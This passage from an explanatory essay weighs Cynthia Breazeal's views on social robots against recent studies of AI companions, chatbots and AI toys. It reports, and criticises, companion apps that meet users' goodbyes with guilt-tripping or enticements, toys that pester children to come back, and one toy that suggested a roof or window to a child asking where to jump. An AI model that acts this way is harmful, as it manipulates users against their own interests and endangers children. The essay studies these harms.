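These groups are small and mostly well educated, and nobody in them had to pay for the features or live with them. Li and colleagues also found that households would not necessarily use the protections they had designed. That depended on whether the robot's benefits outweighed the loss of privacy or the effort of preventing it, on disagreements within the family, on how people expected to feel after living with the robot for a long time, and on how attached they were to it. If attachment affects how carefully people guard their privacy, a maker that encourages attachment can't treat an unused privacy setting as a free choice. It should sell the robot with the protective settings already on.

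Breazeal's remedy is responsible design. In the webinar that Rawding summarises, she said the main users and stakeholders should have a voice while designers are still creating and revising a system. Rawding adds that she thinks ethical design matters particularly when a technology is socially persuasive. The work by Li and colleagues suggests that users can produce a sensible specification if asked. But they can't specify a defence against a gesture they don't notice, and a design session gives them no control over how the company later makes money.

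### What AI literacy can protect against

Breazeal's other remedy is AI literacy, which means understanding what AI systems are, how they work and where they fail, well enough to judge and direct them. Without it, she told Masters of Scale, people can rely on these systems too much or be manipulated through social and emotional channels that they "wouldn't even be aware of".

She thinks people rely too much on AI because they judge it as they would a person. When a person talks well about a subject, listeners reasonably assume that he knows a good deal more about it. This assumption often fails with AI, in her view, because AI produces its answers in a very different way. Her MIT RAISE programme therefore has children make things with AI, including working phone apps, so that they learn its limits and come to see themselves as in charge.

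This should help with over-reliance, because people can learn to catch a bad inference. It should also help with privacy, since a buyer who knows that a robot may send its recordings elsewhere can ask about this before buying. Manipulation is harder to address because, as Breazeal describes it, people may be unaware of the influence. Even if they understand how the machine works, they may not notice the influence when it matters.

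Her group's experiments give some reason for doubt. In another part of the museum study, with 82 visitors, Siegel's team told some of them that the robot was not autonomous and lifted a curtain to show them its operator. Siegel had expected people to give more to a robot they thought was autonomous, but they gave more when they knew a person was controlling it, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. They may have given more because they could see somebody there. MIT Media Lab's *Persuasive Robotics*, a summary of the project, reports that people were also more likely to donate if others saw them shake the robot's hand. The study found no sign that knowing the truth made people give less, though it did not test disclosure separately from the operator's visible presence.

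Children, too, seem little affected by hearing that a robot is a machine and not a friend. Kory Westlund, Martinez and colleagues tested this with 22 children aged 3 to 7 in *Effects of Framing a Robot as a Social Agent*. How the robot, Tega, was introduced affected where the children looked at some points, but not what they said about it. When asked whether Tega could be happy, all the children who answered said it could. Adults don't always heed warnings either. Bell and colleagues cite research in which people gave chatbots sensitive information after being warned not to.

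None of this tests AI literacy as Breazeal teaches it. A proper course in which students build an app might do more than a sentence of introduction. Literacy may be most useful before a robot tries to persuade someone. A person who knows that a robot's manner can sway her could decide in advance never to buy anything on its recommendation. She could also press for better rules, which would fit Breazeal's emphasis on agency. But a four-year-old can't do either, and neither can some of the older people Breazeal wants to build robots for.

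### Duties that need more than good design

A careful company doesn't need a new law to fit a lens cover, store recordings in the home or disclose who can listen to them. Law matters more when people depend on a promise that the company might later want to break.

For example, the people Bell and colleagues interviewed expected HIPAA, the American health privacy law, to cover a home robot used for medical purposes, but it currently doesn't. Somebody who tells a coaching robot about her low mood could easily assume that she has the same confidentiality as at a clinic. Teaching her otherwise would correct the mistake but wouldn't make her information any safer. A company's voluntary promise not to sell recordings also protects people less if a new owner can drop it, and robot companies do fail, as Jibo did.

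Robots need limits on how they persuade people, because telling people about the persuasion may not weaken it. A good rule would let a robot encourage people towards goals they have chosen, but forbid it to use the relationship for anyone else's benefit. A companion could remind its owner to take a walk, but not recommend a brand of shoes in return for payment from the manufacturer. Banning all persuasion would go too far, because it would rule out robots like Autom, the weight-loss coach, which was supposed to keep people recording their meals in a study they had joined to lose weight.

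That rule would cost some companies much more than others. A firm that earns its money from advertising, data or commissions loses income whenever it obeys. One that charges for the robot has less reason to break the rule, although a subscription would still give it a motive to make leaving difficult. Jibo's cheaper rivals came from Amazon and Google, which had other large sources of income. Designers who want to behave well can't remove these incentives by themselves. If the law banned paid recommendations from all companion robots, a careful maker would at least not lose customers to a rival that used them to cut its price.

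## Do her views hold for today's AI companions and chatbots?

Most of the evidence for Breazeal's case comes from robots her group built and placed with people for a few weeks. Chatbots reach far more people, many of whom already use them for the kind of support she had in mind. Pillay (2026) reported in TIME that two-thirds of regular AI users turn to a chatbot at least once a month for emotional support and advice on sensitive personal issues.

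Breazeal discussed chatbots in her Masters of Scale interview, which the podcast Pioneers of AI (2025) released on 11 June 2025. She said that designers must build a healthy relationship into these systems, because people may otherwise rely on them too much or fall for emotional manipulation. She also expected "huge positive outcomes" from designers who start with what people need to thrive. She said humans have to be "calling the shots", whatever the machines can do. In March 2026, CSTA's *One Voice in CS* (2026), a podcast from the Computer Science Teachers Association, similarly summarised her philosophy as using AI to empower people rather than replace them.

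### Who should call the shots

One of her reasons for human authority is now out of date. She said that models don't deeply understand what they generate, and that she would not yet credit them with "true reasoning" or planning. In July 2025, the month after the interview came out, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote full proofs that reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. Any useful definition of "reasoning" would probably include writing those proofs.

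Her case for human authority doesn't depend on that claim, though. A patient with a brilliant surgeon still decides whether to have the operation, because it's her body and she will live with the result. The same goes for somebody who asks a chatbot whether to leave her husband. Better reasoning can also make a machine more persuasive, which makes Breazeal's worry about manipulation more serious.

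Over-reliance looks different now. As models improve, people who assume that a fluent chatbot is knowledgeable will be right more often, and people who defer to it on questions of fact will regret it less often. They could still lose the habit of deciding for themselves, or take advice from a system that serves somebody else's interests. So people need to keep authority over their goals, even on subjects where they would be unwise to overrule the chatbot about the facts.

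### What carries over from robots

When ChatGPT's users discovered that they could have long personal conversations with a machine, Breazeal said her group had studied this for decades and "could have told you that". She has a point about how people respond to machines. In the 1990s people treated six-legged laboratory robots as living things, so it's not surprising that they bond with software that remembers their troubles.

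The benefits may not carry over as well. If she is right that physical presence strengthens social engagement, a chatbot should do less good per minute than Jibo. But people can talk to a chatbot all day, whereas Jibo's sessions with students lasted a few minutes and followed established exercises.

Breazeal told MIT that a robot also suits family life because everyone in the room can join in, whereas her own children shut out everything around them when they picked up their tablets. A chatbot on a phone has the same problem. Her group also found that children don't mistake Tega for a human friend, but Tega was a furry robot that played language games. Children might more easily mistake a voice that can discuss anything for a human friend.

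### Time with other people

In the same MIT interview, from about 2016, Breazeal brought up the worry that people were spending too much time interacting with things that aren't human. She thought the question was important, but that there was "not enough evidence" that this was harming them. She said children in particular needed a balance, with time to play outside and be with friends. That was a reasonable answer when few people owned a machine that could hold a conversation for hours, but researchers now have more evidence.

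In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 adults either to chat with Replika, a popular companion app, or to play word games, for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. They found no overall harm, and no significant difference between the groups in loneliness, social health or relationships. But the required use totalled only three and a half hours, and the researchers paid people to take part, so we can learn little from the trial about people who choose to spend every evening with a chatbot.

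Guingrich and Graziano also found that people who wanted company more tended to see Replika as more humanlike, and that those who saw it that way reported a bigger effect on their relationships with family and friends. The researchers consider this a possible cause for concern. However, their measure ignored whether the effect was good or bad, so a user who thought Replika had greatly helped her friendships counted the same as one who thought it had greatly harmed them. The finding still matters for Breazeal because she designs machines that people will respond to socially. If seeing a machine as humanlike makes it affect other relationships, her robots could have larger effects, good or bad, than a plainer chatbot.

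Longer studies are less reassuring. In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year. When people used chatbots more for social purposes, they later felt lonelier, as measured by a single question about emotional isolation. On a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but using chatbots did not significantly predict feeling less connected. Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory and urge caution. PsyPost's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* reports their theory that easy but shallow conversations with AI may crowd out more rewarding ones with people.

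Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, tested the crowding-out idea on users of Character.AI, an app where people talk to invented characters. They surveyed 1,182 users, then surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. Those who used chatbots more intensively at the second survey spent less time with other people in person, and those who spent less time with others had lower wellbeing.

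The links were small. Users one standard deviation above average in intensity of use were about 0.17 standard deviations below average in time spent with people. The indirect link between chatbot use and wellbeing, through less time with people, was about 0.02 standard deviations. Zhang and colleagues asked about in-person contact only in the second survey, so they can't tell whether chatbot use reduced time with friends or whether people with fewer friends around used chatbots more. They adjusted for the 63 per cent of users who didn't return, but that can't remove every bias.

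Two other findings are similar. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports that people with small social networks who sought emotional support from companions had lower wellbeing. That work came from one of the laboratories behind the Character.AI study. HIIT's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* reports that, in a comparison of Reddit posts, Replika users showed more signs of loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts than similar people did. The researchers used statistical methods to isolate the app's effect, but the users they interviewed had often turned to a companion after a bereavement or a break-up, which is hard to adjust for fully.

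Breazeal couldn't fairly repeat her 2016 answer today, because there is now some evidence of harm. That evidence only weakly suggests that chatbots cause the harm, and the effects in the Character.AI study are small. The evidence is most worrying for isolated people, who also have the most to gain if her argument from scarcity is right.

Her remedy has held up better than her answer. Zhang and colleagues suggest that companions should join in with a user's partner, family or friends and help them do things together, which is close to what Breazeal wants robots to do in assisted living. Anyone who builds such a companion should check whether its users see more of other people, which the dormitory trial's main measures couldn't have shown.

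### When the user says goodbye

A companion that supports human relationships also has to let its user leave. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) examined what companion apps do when users say goodbye. In records from three chatbots, users did so in 12 to 23 per cent of conversations and in more than half of the longest ones, so the most engaged users are especially likely to tell an app that they are leaving.

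The researchers then had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, play the user on widely downloaded companion apps. In each of 1,200 conversations, it exchanged a few messages with a companion and said goodbye. The app replied manipulatively in 37 per cent of cases. Some replies tried to make the user feel guilty ("You're leaving already?"), while others tempted the user to stay with a selfie or a secret.

In experiments with 3,300 American adults, such replies increased what people did in the chat after saying goodbye by up to 14 times. That multiple probably exaggerates the effect, since people normally do very little after saying goodbye. It is more troubling that they stayed out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment.

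HBS AI Institute's *The Prompt* (2026), a summary of the same research from Harvard Business School, adds that people who sensed an intent to manipulate were less likely to stay because they were curious. This partly supports Breazeal's faith in AI literacy, at least against tricks this crude.

Her design principles rule out such tactics, but her measure of success is uncomfortably close to the apps'. She told MIT that in social robotics "the core value enabler is engagement", and her group counted days of use as an achievement in its weight-loss trial. That is defensible because the dieters had chosen the goal themselves. More engagement after a user has said goodbye doesn't serve anything the user has asked for.

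It may still serve the company. De Freitas and colleagues point out that companion apps earn money from advertising, subscriptions and in-app purchases, all of which benefit from longer use. When Jibo told people to discuss religion with somebody else, it ended a conversation that a companion app company would have a financial reason to continue.

Manipulation can also hurt a company's business. In the last experiment, people who received manipulative farewells said they were more likely to quit the app and criticize it, especially if the language was needy or coercive. That gives a company concerned with its long-term interests a reason to avoid manipulation. But these were only stated intentions, while a manager can see extra minutes of use the same day. Breazeal's principles are a good guide for a company that wants to follow them, but they give no reason to expect that a company paid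 for engagement will do so.

### Toys without a teacher

AI toys have a similar problem, and children are less able to spot it. In January 2026, Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* rated three talking toys (Grem, Bondu and Miko 3) an unacceptable risk. Common Sense Media, a non-profit that studies young people and technology, advises against AI toys for children aged five and under and urges caution up to the age of 12.

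Its testers used accounts with stated ages of 6 to 13 and judged 27 per cent of the toys' outputs unsuitable for children. When a tester posing as an eight-year-old asked where to jump from besides a bunk bed, Miko 3 suggested "your roof, or a window". The testers raised risky subjects on purpose, so a child in ordinary play would probably hear fewer such answers, but even one like Miko 3's is unacceptable. Only 4 per cent of parents whose children use AI toys report that one has said something inappropriate, though a further 33 per cent aren't sure.

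The way the toys win affection is harder to separate from Breazeal's work. Common Sense Media objects to toys that remember earlier conversations, personalise their replies and react with excitement to what a child is doing. Her robot Tega also adapts to what a child did in earlier sessions, and it widens its eyes at the child's stories.

The main differences are in the setting. Researchers arranged a limited number of sessions with Tega around language games, and no one's sales depended on a child wanting another. When testers ignored Bondu, it sent repeated messages to draw them back. Some toys are marketed as constant companions but limit free use to 30 hours a month, so a family may have to pay to keep a companion their child already loves.

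The toys also fail Breazeal's test of asking the people affected, as her group did when it consulted parents and teachers about Tega's role. The toy companies are selling companionship, which most parents don't want. In Common Sense Media's poll, 70 per cent of parents said that helping their child learn was very or extremely important in an AI toy, but only 22 per cent wanted it to be a companion, and 56 per cent said they did not.

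Dana Suskind, a professor of surgery and paediatrics at the University of Chicago, argues that AI friends are too "deferential", because children learn to compromise by quarrelling with people and making up afterwards, according to The Hechinger Report. Her objection applies to good toys as well as bad ones. Michigan Public's *'The Trojan Teddy Bear'* (2026) reports that she considered using that title for her book on the subject.

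Breazeal sees the lack of friction as an advantage because children can make mistakes in front of Tega without embarrassment. Both views can be right, since a child practising new words gains from a partner who won't laugh at her but also needs friends who sometimes refuse to play her game. This is a good reason to use such a robot only for lessons.

Children may pick up attitudes from a robot. Breazeal told MIT about a randomised trial in which one robot showed curiosity and treated mistakes as a way to learn, while another was positive but not curious. Children who played with the curious robot became more curious. If children can learn curiosity from a robot, they might also learn to expect friends to always agree with them.

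Nobody knows yet whether Breazeal's views hold for today's AI companions and chatbots. *What we still don't know about AI and children's relationships* (Shah and Murphy-Reuter, 2026) reports a review of more than 30 policy documents and reports on children and AI. Only about one in twenty looked at relationships and attachment. Shah and Murphy-Reuter also describe a toy with a flat battery that told a five-year-old to find a charger. He began searching the house, and the toy never suggested asking an adult.

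Making a toy less affectionate won't solve this. Spichak (2026) reports that when a five-year-old told an AI toy "I love you", it reminded the child to follow its guidelines. When another child told the toy it was time for bed, it replied that it did not sleep. Tega's designers spent years working out how a robot should play with a child. A company that puts a chatbot into a soft toy can skip that work, and the toy may be a poor companion as well as bad for attachment.

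### The call to stop

Some scholars of flourishing think better design won't be enough. VanderWeele and Teubner (2026), of Harvard's Human Flourishing Program, argue in *Flourishing Considerations for AI* that developers should discontinue most or all relational chatbots. The program measures how well people's lives are going by their happiness, health, meaning, character, relationships and financial security. In *Can We Remain Human in the Age of AI?*, VanderWeele goes further and says developers should discontinue all relational chatbots.

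VanderWeele and Teubner accept that a companion may relieve loneliness for a while. But they expect it to take time and motivation away from meeting people, and they expect its endless sympathy to make real friends and partners seem disappointing. As more people withdraw, those around them have less company too. VanderWeele and Teubner also think that many of AI's benefits are means to other ends, whereas relationships are part of living well. On that view, a better mood score can't simply make up for a lost friendship. Breazeal can't dismiss this argument as relying on a different idea of flourishing, because hers also includes relationships.

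Breazeal has a reply in her comment to MIT that robots are valuable because they are not human, and that nobody needs a copy of what friends and family already provide. Much of her work also fits an exception that VanderWeele and Teubner allow for tools that help people build a skill and then return to each other, such as AI that helps autistic children with social interaction. Breazeal praised similar work by the roboticist Brian Scassellati, in which a session with a robot makes a child more sociable and a clinician builds on that. A reading partner in a classroom could qualify too.

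Jibo is harder to judge as a companion. Under the Harvard argument, a robot could probably coach people through gratitude exercises, but not as a friend. Yet in the pandemic trial the companion worked better than the coach, which is Breazeal's best evidence against a complete halt. The trial lasted only eight weeks, so it can't show how a companion affects friendships over several years of ordinary life.

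VanderWeele and Teubner want developers to justify such products and to be held morally and legally responsible if they damage human relationships. That seems a fair demand for an open-ended companion on general sale, given what the year-long studies found. The evidence does not support a complete halt. The harms they predict are plausible, but the one randomised trial among the recent studies found no overall effect, and a halt would also stop the longer trials that could settle the question.

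A halt would also be hard to define. Zhang and colleagues found that heavy users of Character.AI used it more for companionship a year later, whatever their main reason for using it had been at the start. They think general-purpose chatbots can become companions in the same way. A developer could close every product it sells as a friend and still have millions of people confiding in its homework helper. Breazeal's demand that designers build in a healthy relationship would apply to that chatbot too, provided someone checks how its users' lives are going a year later.
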